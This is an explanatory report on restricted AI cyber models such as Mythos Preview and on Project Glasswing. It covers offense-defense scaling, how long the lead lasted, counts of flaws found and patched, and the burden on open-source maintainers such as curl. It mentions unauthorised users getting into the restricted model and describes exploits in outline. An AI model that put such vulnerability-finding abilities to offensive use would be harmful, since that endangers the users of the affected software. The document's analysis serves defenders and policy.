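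For a flaw with a published patch, then, the head start may end within days, however long the lead in models lasts. This can make the outcome in the example much worse. Suppose that 70% of installations update eventually but only 30% do so before someone has written an exploit. On the day the exploit appears, users have closed 9% of the doors, and another 21% are still open and can be found from the published patches.

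Keeping a flaw secret is safer only if nobody else is going to find it. At RAND's rediscovery rate of about 6% a year, a secret flaw might do no harm for a long time, and publishing a fix that many users ignore could leave them worse off. If several people with AI tools find the same flaw in the same week, secrecy gives very little protection. The evidence from the Linux kernel therefore favours patching quickly, and it means that how quickly users install patches matters more than it did in 2017.

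### What happens when both sides search harder

AI lets attackers and defenders look for more flaws with the same effort. Years before Mythos, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked who gains when both sides scale up together. Their model has a system with N flaws, in which the attacker finds A of them and the defender D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is

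E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is what the attacker finds. The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any given flaw. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, each further discovery leaves the attacker with fewer, and once it has found all ten, the attacker has none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling. They see the same pattern in ground warfare, where a wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because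 the enemy can walk round the half-wall.

A head start lets the defender avoid the dangerous middle of the table by finding most of the flaws before attackers arrive. If the defender has already found nine of the ten flaws when attackers arrive who can find five, the attackers can expect 0.5 zero-days. If both sides had found five, the attackers could have expected 2.5.

This works only if every flaw found is fixed, as the model assumes. If maintainers patch only half of the nine, the attackers can expect 2.75 usable flaws, slightly more than at the worst point in the table. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the same theory to organisations that are slow to protect themselves, and points out that the good end of the curve depends on companies investing in defence, since attackers who scale up will beat a company that does nothing.

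Garfinkel and Dafoe made two other assumptions that AI affects, one in the defender's favour and the other in the attacker's. They assumed that the two sides' discoveries were unrelated, and worked out that any correlation would help the defender. They already suspected that highly optimised tools would produce more correlated discoveries than people searching by hand, and the duplicate reports on the Linux list fit that suspicion. They also assumed that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. Paina and colleagues observe that in 2026 AI writes code faster than people can review it. New code brings new flaws, so on this model defence wins in the long run only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers add more.

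### How long did the lead last?

The best attempt to measure Anthropic's lead is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one scale and plotted models on it by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. At that pace, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026.

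OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was itself about three months ahead of the trend, which puts it about four months behind Mythos Preview, rather than seven, with a wide margin of error. Some people had seen no gap. Epoch AI explains that they were often comparing GPT-5.5 with an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about equal, or using tests on which both models already scored close to the maximum. Glasswing partners received a much stronger version of Mythos Preview.

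The published estimates are fairly close when counted from April, or from June in Anthropic's case. The third estimate comes from *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the American think tank IAPS, and concerns Chinese models in general, not only their cyber abilities.

| Source | Estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months ahead of trend (3 to 13) | November 2026 (July 2026 to May 2027) |
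| Anthropic | Many other companies within 6 to 12 months | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| IAPS | Chinese models 7 months behind American ones | November 2026 |

At least one rival kept to this timetable. OpenAI had clearly passed the April version of Mythos by 5 November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. The base model, GPT-6 Astra, solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, whereas Mythos Preview had usually failed to finish a far easier range.

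The head start lasts until attackers can use an equally good model, so a rival that builds one but restricts it in the same way does not end it. Freely downloadable (open-weight) models were still well behind in the autumn. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) describes a search for flaws in 12 parts of Windows. The strongest model, listed as Sol, found 116 distinct bugs, while three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each.

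A criminal may not mind being behind, though. DeepSeek's model found its 19 bugs for about $11 each, the lowest cost of any model in the test, and their estimated value in bug bounties was $68,000. According to IAPS, the British government thinks that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, twice as fast as before. A seven-month delay therefore covers nearly two doublings, when it used to cover less than one. This makes the same lead more valuable, but the models attackers get when it ends are also far stronger than the ones they had when it began.

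All of these dates assume that only the selected organisations have the restricted model. But Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that Anthropic was investigating the claim. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access.

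The report describes no harm from these few curious users, but a criminal gang with the same access would have had a comparable model immediately instead of after seven months. A forecast of when other laboratories will catch up cannot account for such access. Every organisation that joins a programme adds people and accounts that someone could exploit, so widening access to protect more defenders also makes it harder to keep the model from attackers.

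### Do attackers already have tools that are nearly as good?

Some sceptics think the head start was small to begin with. If cheaper models find the same flaws, withholding one model denies attackers little, and the organisations that get it gain less than Anthropic suggests.

The sceptics have a good case when it comes to finding flaws. After Mythos Preview arrived, serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that spending on the search also rose, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic alone, so older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The model found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program that AI tools had already scanned several times, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence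 that the model did better than earlier tools.

Searchers may have nearly run out of flaws to find in curl. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) considers what happens when a field approaches this kind of limit. The leader's better model no longer gives much of an advantage, and safety depends on whether the task itself favours attack or defence. In a codebase like curl's, this helps the defender, who has already fixed most of the flaws anyone could find, but few programs get that much attention.

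The answer to the sceptics is that finding a flaw is only part of an attack. A real break-in usually takes many steps, and small differences in skill add up. Suppose one model succeeds at each step 96% of the time and another 90%, and a single failure ends the attempt. Over 32 steps, the first finishes about 27% of attempts and the second about 3%, a roughly eightfold difference. These numbers are invented, and a real attacker can retry a failed step, but the pattern resembles what AISI found in April, when it saw a marked improvement on attacks with many steps. According to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

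Epoch AI takes a position between the two sides. It considers Mythos Preview a clear advance in writing exploits, but is unsure how much better the model is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on careers and global problems, put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50%. But in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin also gives the argument that the comparison with other models matters less than what the model can do and how fast such abilities are growing. If several companies' models can already break into systems, that is a reason to patch faster, even if it weakens the case for restricting any one model.

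Skill at writing exploits also helps defenders with their bottleneck, because it shows which suspected flaws are real. Epoch AI thinks the main practical gains from Mythos Preview may be fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws are serious. Both save time for the people who check reports and write patches. Two Glasswing partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, noticed that the model could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack. A security team that uses the model to learn which minor bugs fit together can fix those first, rather than leaving them for later as low priorities.

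## What did the first recipients find, and how much was fixed?

By July 2026 the organisations in Project Glasswing had found at least 129,000 vulnerabilities, but outsiders cannot tell how many they fixed. More is known about Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects, which by 2 November had found 37,966 suspected flaws and led to 5,087 reports to maintainers and 629 patches.

A company can tell its engineers to fix a flaw it finds in its own product, but when Anthropic finds a flaw in somebody else's project, it can only report it, perhaps suggest a patch, and wait. The fix rate from one kind of search is therefore a poor guide to the fix rate from the other.

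### What the partners reported

In April Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days, by 6 July. It published *Project Glasswing: An initial update* on 22 May. According to Anthropic, its roughly 50 partners had by then found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two grades on a four-step scale. Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Anthropic was withholding most details of individual flaws until the patches were in wide use.

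Anthropic gave a much larger figure on 6 October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Glasswing between April and July, and 5,500 more from open-source scanning up to October. Unlike the May figure, this total includes flaws of every severity. More than 33,000 of them, about a quarter, had so far been rated high or critical.

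The 129,000 comes from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but that multiplier is a guess. Partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer, in which case the partners that didn't answer would add less on average than those that did.

Neither the May update nor the October figures include a total for the partners' fixes, though the May update offers some indirect evidence. Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times the usual number of patches, Microsoft expected its batches of patches to keep growing for some time, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. But these figures do not separate the flaws Mythos Preview found from the rest.

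### From suspected flaw to patch in open-source code

Anthropic's own search had covered more than 1,000 open-source projects by May. The results are on a public dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed, mostly by outside firms | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
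| Confirmed as real | 1,587 of those | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Reports reach maintainers by two routes, so the stages do not follow directly from one another. On the slower route, one of six security firms working with Anthropic reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report. By November these firms had reviewed about a sixth of the suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers this way. That left as many as 4,100 confirmed flaws unreported. The real backlog is smaller because some of those flaws were already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed.

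The other 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. That left roughly 28,000 suspected flaws that nobody had reviewed or reported.

Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports and patched 629 flaws. The meaning of "patched" is slightly uncertain. The dashboard describes these as fixes that maintainers have created and released, but the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) requires only that a patch has "landed", which usually means that it is in the project's code. A patch can land weeks before the next release, and neither definition requires users to have installed it.

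In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that its policy allowed before publication, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who handle reports were already overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker, because by early September every report made before the May update was more than 90 days old. When Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, looked at the dashboard at that time, it showed 421 patches. Even if all 421 were for the 1,596 flaws reported before the May update, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of those flaws.

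The backlog also grew. Between the May and November updates, Anthropic's count of reports rose by about 3,500 and its count of patches by about 530, which is between six and seven new reports for every patch. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but the programme was so new that only quick fixes could have been counted.

From 1 January 2027, maintainers will have less time to fix flaws before Anthropic shares the details. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, with a possible 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. The shorter deadlines may speed up some fixes, but if patching continues at the pace of 2026, they would also make many flaws public before a patch exists.

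### What the "6 per cent" claim counts

The best-known figure for Glasswing's fixes comes from Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard. Lorenc (2026) wrote in *The hardest fork*, a post from 28 May, that Glasswing had got "about 6% of its findings upstreamed", meaning fixed in the original open-source project. Lorenc gave no source, but the figure matches Anthropic's dashboard from six days earlier, which showed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched, or 6.1%. Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

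If that is the basis, the claim is accurate but narrower than it sounds, because it covers only flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. It leaves out everything the partners fixed in their own products and the suspected flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported. Of all 23,019 suspected flaws found by May, 0.4% had been patched. By November, the share patched had risen to 12.4% of reported flaws and 1.7% of all suspected ones.

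The 6% average combines very different rates for serious and minor flaws. By Anthropic's estimate, 530 of the reported flaws were of high or critical severity, and maintainers had patched 75 of these, or 14%. They had patched only about 2% of the rest. Maintainers with little time were apparently working on the most dangerous flaws first.

An even lower count appeared in the autumn, when VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the discrepancy: VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings, whereas the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. On the dashboard's measure, patches rose by 208 over the same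 period. That is slow for a programme that added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws in those two months, but far from the standstill VulnCheck described.

### Mozilla, Cloudflare and XBOW

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gave the clearest account of flaws found and fixed. While testing Mythos Preview, it fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, a bibliography, lists Mozilla's account and notes that April brought more security bugs than the previous 15 months combined.

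The difference between the two versions is striking, but this was not a controlled test. Mozilla's engineers had more experience of searching with AI by the second round, and Anthropic did not say in its update whether they spent the same time and money on both rounds.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, searched the systems its service depends on most. It found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Its team judged the false-alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers. Anthropic's summary does not include the number of bugs Cloudflare had fixed.

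XBOW, a security-testing platform, tested how well Mythos Preview could break into web applications and found it a "significant step up over all existing models". XBOW also praised the model's precision relative to the amount of text it used. These results support the claim that the model is good at exploitation, but they don't show how many flaws were fixed.

### Who counted, and who judged the severity?

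The partners' totals are the weakest part of the evidence. Anthropic collected them from organisations that it had chosen and whose early use it had subsidised. It has not published a list of the findings or explained what partners had to do to call a flaw "verified". The security writer Bruce Schneier complained about this in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), where he wrote that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was in effect asking people to trust it.

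Outsiders can check more of the open-source results. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the finding's full text. When Anthropic later releases the text, anyone can recalculate the hash to check whether the text has been changed, although a match does not prove that the flaw was real. Anthropic's ledger of these findings held 7,349 entries in November. Many show only a hash and a date, or a severity rating with no description of the flaw, although VulnCheck described all of them as public.

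Mythos Preview tends to overrate severity. In May, reviewers gave a high or critical rating to only 62.4% of the flaws the model had rated that way. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Both comparisons suggest that a little over half of the model's serious ratings are correct. Anthropic does not say in its update who rated the partners' 10,000 flaws. If the model did, and overrated them at a similar rate, about 6,000 would be high or critical, which is still a very large number for a few weeks' work.

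The dashboard's most favourable figure is its true-positive rate of 94.2%, the share of the 6,376 reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed as real. Anthropic prioritises the most serious findings, so these are not a random sample, and the rate may differ for the other 31,590. Anthropic also counts a flaw as a true positive if someone has already reported it, or if the maintainer does not plan to fix it because attackers could hardly reach it.

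Reports that the firms did not review seem less reliable, at least in one project. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. That share is probably higher than average.

Another reason VulnCheck considered the 94.2% suspicious was that the number of findings marked as duplicates had jumped from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. It took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's glossary, however, defines these duplicates as second copies of its own findings. Anthropic found that it had reported many of them, and it lowered its totals in November. The jump therefore shows that maintainers were receiving the same bug more than once, which wasted their time, but it does not show that outsiders had found the bugs first.

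There is better evidence that delaying reports is risky. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also describes a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the security company AISLE found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Nobody was harmed in these cases, but an attacker could have found the same flaws while they were waiting to be reported.

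### Would older models or ordinary tools have found the same flaws?

Generally available models could certainly have found some of these vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote in May that many such models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Its dashboard does not show how many flaws Mythos Preview found, because the totals include flaws found by other Claude models.

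The strongest example is Anthropic's own Claude Security, a tool that scans business customers' code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's update credits Claude Opus 4.7, though people sometimes credit Mythos. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* names the later Opus 4.8. Both Opus models were on general sale, so businesses outside the selected group made the repairs without the restricted model.

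Those 2,100 patches in three weeks far exceed the 97 that open-source maintainers had made by the same date. Anthropic says this is because businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a process of private reporting. This suggests that more staff to review reports and write patches could protect more people than a stronger model would. However, Anthropic gave no severity ratings for the 2,100, and the patches would matter much less if the problems they fixed were trivial.

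Cheap models can also reproduce some of the publicised discoveries. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) describes a search with two open-weight models that took two minutes and cost $0.75. It produced eight findings, two of which matched examples that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. The search matched Mythos Preview only in finding these flaws, not in exploiting them. It is also easier to design a search for a flaw that has already been announced than for an unknown one.

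Schneier went further and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but the short post gives no evidence. Lorenc, who had seen some of the findings, took the opposite view. Lorenc said the model picked a few dozen problems out of the thousands that ordinary code scanners already report, then combined them into a far more serious attack that the scanners had not identified.

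The dispute would be easier to settle if someone gave an older model the same code, budget and human help as Mythos Preview and compared the flaws that maintainers then fixed. None of the published totals comes from such a comparison. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos Preview is a real improvement over Opus 4.6, but they do not resolve Epoch AI's doubt about how much the newer model adds on a fixed budget.

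### Who gained when a recipient fixed its own code?

Who a fix protects depends on who runs the code. Mozilla gives Firefox away, so people who installed version 150 benefited from Mozilla's search for vulnerabilities without needing access to Mythos Preview. A fix at Cloudflare can protect the websites that use its network without their owners doing anything.

The open-source search also helped people without access. One of the most serious flaws it found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit that forged certificates, the digital documents that browsers and devices use to check that a website is genuine. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked legitimate. The maintainers have patched the flaw, and any manufacturer can now use the corrected code, but owners of existing devices still need an update from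 the manufacturer.

More recently, weaknesses that Claude found led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to remote machines. These weaknesses were among 493 security issues Claude found in 25 open-source projects (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*).

The best documented fixes that stayed inside a firm are Anthropic's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the issues were in the company's own systems, separate from its open-source work. Nobody else runs those systems, so there was no patch to pass on. The public may still gain if the repairs make it harder for thieves to steal a dangerous model or customers' data.

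The internal total is almost 29 times the number of patches in open-source projects. The comparison is rough, because a "security issue" can be as minor as a careless setting, and EconoTimes does not say which of the issues Mythos found. A company will also naturally repair its own systems faster than volunteers can repair theirs. But if a programme reports only the total number of flaws fixed, it could look very successful even if most of the benefit stayed with its members.

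### Did attacks become less common?

These counts are not enough to answer that question. VulnCheck comes closest because it tracks flaws that attackers are known to have used. By 9 November it had found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of all entries published in 2026. Attackers had exploited two of them, one in the publishing system Ghost and the other in Rejetto HTTP File Server.

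Attackers may have had little use for the other 440 flaws, or maintainers may have fixed them in time. To tell which, we would need to know how often attackers exploit similar flaws found by other means, and how quickly users installed the patches. The count also excludes any flaws the partners fixed privately.

Anthropic's May update describes one attack that Mythos Preview helped a bank, a Glasswing partner, to detect and stop. A criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to set up a $1.5 million transfer. This was fraud, however, and fixing software flaws would not necessarily have stopped it.

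The British authorities saw AI-assisted attacks rise in the autumn, but that does not prove that Glasswing failed, since there might have been more attacks without it. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, published on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) assessed six months of the programme and concluded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

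## What happens to small open-source maintainers?

Since October 2026, open-source maintainers have been able to ask Anthropic to search their code for flaws free of charge. They still have to read the reports, write the fixes and release them, often in their spare time. Maintainers who have written publicly about 2026 complain much more about the number of reports than about lacking a model of their own.

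### Why small projects are the hardest case

A flaw in code maintained by a handful of people can affect more machines than a flaw in a famous product. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, estimates that its code library runs in about 30 billion installations, including cars, printers and medical devices. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and earlier posts on the same blog, he describes curl as a group of loosely connected people with a website, a few mailing lists and some code repositories. It is not a company or a charity, and no foundation hosts it.

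A vetting process designed for companies does not fit an open-source project like curl. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program asks organisations for a registration number, which curl does not have because it is not a legal entity. Its maintainers could apply as individuals, but only for the lowest tier, while a company that uses curl can apply for a higher one.

Maintainers are also short of money. In September 2025 eight organisations that run shared open-source services wrote in an open letter, the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025), that most maintainers of critical projects "still receive little or no sustained support" and carry the responsibility in their personal time. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard believes that some of the most critical software on the internet has only one or two maintainers, who work on it in their spare time. These are judgements rather than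 survey figures, and the letter's signatories were asking for funding, but both they and Lorenc know the projects well.

Lorenc adds that maintainers owe the companies that use their code nothing. They have signed no contract, and sometimes nobody can even reach them.

### Which problems would access to a model solve?

A small project may lack a strong model, time to deal with reports, or money to pay for fixes. Access to a model fully solves only the first problem.

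Access is still useful to maintainers, who can search their code before strangers do, check whether a suspected flaw is real and ask for a draft patch. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026), the Linux Foundation's chief executive, says that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux developer who was at first sceptical of AI tools, came to think some of their patches were "pretty good".

Maintainers can now get the model's findings without access to the model. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which regularly scans any project that joins. Anthropic can offer this without strict vetting because the project receives only the results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest danger comes from letting people prompt a model directly,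 and that sharing a specific output, such as a patch, is much safer. However, this gives maintainers less control. Stenberg did not think Anthropic had told projects which model it used or how often it would scan them again.

Lack of time is harder to solve. Somebody who knows the code must decide whether each finding matters, then check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. Suppose a volunteer has three free hours a week and each report takes three hours. A batch of 45 reports would take 45 weeks. From January, Anthropic will allow 45 days for less serious flaws, and in that time the volunteer would finish six reports. A model could shorten the work on each report, but it would also help other people send more reports.

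A grant might let a maintainer work on security during the week, or pay somebody to check reports. But most of the help AI companies offer comes as credits for their own products, which can pay for more scans and draft patches but not for a maintainer's time.

### From a partner's scan to a volunteer's inbox

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, tried to do as much of the work as possible before reports reached volunteers. As a Glasswing participant, it scanned 230 of its code repositories with Claude Mythos 5 over three days in August 2026.

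Preparing for the scan took longer than running it. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* explains that 75 project committees, with more than 180 repositories between them, first wrote or checked a threat model, which describes what a program has to protect, what it trusts by design and which problems are outside its scope. The foundation's security team reviewed every threat model. With this guidance, the AI model spent less effort rediscovering the developers' deliberate decisions, and a scan cost about a fifth less.

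The serious findings came with draft patches that had already been separately reviewed. The security team then sent sensitive findings to the affected project's private mailing list, starting with the most urgent. It judged urgency by how people use the software as well as by the severity rating. The teams wrote that a volunteer shouldn't have to give up free time for a serious flaw in code that nobody can reach.

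The volunteers could not read the findings until then. They had to decide what each one meant for their code and fix it on their own schedule. The foundation called this a work in progress and did not say how many fixes had been made, so it is too early to say how much safer Apache's users are.

curl has no foundation staff to prepare its reports, but it can get good ones. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw found with OSS Scanner. If curl uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could make curl reuse memory it had already given up, and so run the attacker's code on the user's machine. The report included a packaged test environment in which the maintainers could reproduce the problem, and Stenberg recommended both as "awesome".

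Even so, the curl team had a lot of work left. It confirmed the flaw within hours and then assessed its severity. An attack would need an upload of roughly the right size, knowledge of the victim's type of processor and a precise sequence of events in memory, so the team rated the flaw high rather than critical. The team wrote a fix and brought the next release forward by two weeks. For each confirmed vulnerability, curl publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions, explains the mistake and records when it entered the code.

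### How curl went from bad reports to too many good ones

curl had trouble with AI long before Mythos. Heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* (2026) recalls that Stenberg was already "fed up" with AI-written bug reports in 2025 and was still complaining about their quality at the start of 2026. Many described flaws that did not exist. curl had a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report real flaws, on a platform called HackerOne. Stenberg ended it, although curl later returned to HackerOne and in October was still using it for private reports.

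In May Stenberg published the result of the Mythos scan in a post titled *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026). He opens by stressing that "vulnerability" in the title is singular, and calls the publicity around the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". The scan had reported five vulnerabilities. According to *Q&A*, an online summary of the post, Stenberg found that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

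People kept finding flaws in curl after the Mythos scan. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the scan led to a release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl. One of them had been in the code for 25 years. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. A single disappointing scan was therefore poor evidence that a careful project had few flaws left, even if most of the later finds were minor.

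The reports also improved, which Anthropic links to better models. Models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Stenberg says that invented reports have almost disappeared since the spring, and that the new difficulty is "high volume, high quality". In recent months curl has received hundreds of vulnerability reports, all involving AI in some way. They are far too long and often repetitive, but many include a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be hard for a reporter to produce.

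Good reports take more work than bad ones because the maintainers can't throw them away. When some people advise Stenberg to "ignore the slop", he answers that a real vulnerability endangers users whoever or whatever found it. Some curl developers also sell support to customers who expect secure releases. The project can't dismiss even the least serious flaws, because if it refuses to list a real one in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will list it. Each set of fixes also brings more reports, as other researchers use AI to look for gaps in the fixes and similar mistakes in nearby code.

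Other projects were under the same strain. In April, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, described a "seemingly unending deluge" (Stanley, 2026, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). His projects already limited secrecy to 90 days, but he wrote the next day that "our processes are bursting at the seams". In May, Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. It now considers maintainers' existing workload when deciding whom to contact.

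curl gave up on keeping most reports private. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, and has kept only high and critical ones secret. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below the high level. Stenberg hopes that working in the open will bring in more people to check reports, improve fixes and write advisories. "We must act to survive," he wrote.

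Stenberg admits that the change lets attackers read about a minor flaw before a release contains the fix. He thinks this is acceptable because the flaws are not terrible, but each severity rating covers a single flaw, and Mythos Preview can combine minor bugs into a serious attack. A public list of unfixed minor bugs may therefore be more useful to an attacker with a strong model than the ratings indicate.

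### What happened when curl asked for a scan

In late October the curl maintainer Max Dymond applied to join OSS Scanner, and Anthropic quickly accepted the project. Early on 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low, as well as 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg entered the 45 into the public tracker over several days so as not to overwhelm his colleagues. They reached these first verdicts:

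| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

A maintainer who applied the patch suggested in the incorrect report would have replaced correct code in curl with code that had the vulnerability the report described.

Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something to fix, but OSS Scanner classified too many bugs as vulnerabilities. About 80% of its reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Part of the difference arose because curl had begun to apply a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Most of the problems were also theoretical, meaning no user was known to have run into them.

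Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often the maintainers had to work through a long report and write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg described the results. He is considering leaving the programme if the findings remain so trivial. That would be a loss, since the same tool found the serious upload flaw in September. Stenberg acknowledges that somebody else would probably have reported the 45 problems anyway.

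Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends maintainers bug reports that nobody has reviewed, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. Anthropic created it because human review was slowing its own search for bugs. Projects that join get results sooner, but their maintainers take over the checking that Anthropic and its six security firms could not keep up with.

Stenberg much prefers the way AISLE, the vulnerability-finding company, has worked with curl. Over about a year, AISLE's engineers found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. They also contributed several dozen changes to the code. Stenberg has "nothing but positive experiences" of the partnership and credits the skilled people behind the tools.

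curl is in a better position than most projects to cope with all this. Sponsors and support customers help to pay for Stenberg to work on it full-time, and he thanks eight other core maintainers by name. A lone volunteer who received the same email would have nobody to share it with.

### What help have maintainers received?

AI companies began offering help before the Glasswing announcement. On 17 March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the foundation's bodies manage the money: Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

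In April Zemlin reported that Anthropic had donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The $4 million total equals 4% of the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic promised across Glasswing. According to Anthropic's dashboard, 680 projects had received its vulnerability reports by November. If Anthropic had instead divided the $4 million equally among them, each would have got about $5,900, which might pay a developer for a week or two.

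The table lists the main offers with a stated value, along with the subscriptions and free scans. One of the smaller offers came from depthfirst, a security company that sells its own scanning system.

| Date in 2026 | From | Form and size | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | $10 million in credits | Teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure |
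| February | Anthropic | Six-month subscriptions for up to 10,000 people | Maintainers of widely used projects |
| March | OpenAI | Six-month subscriptions | Core maintainers |
| March | Seven donors | $12.5 million in grants | Open-source security, through Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF |
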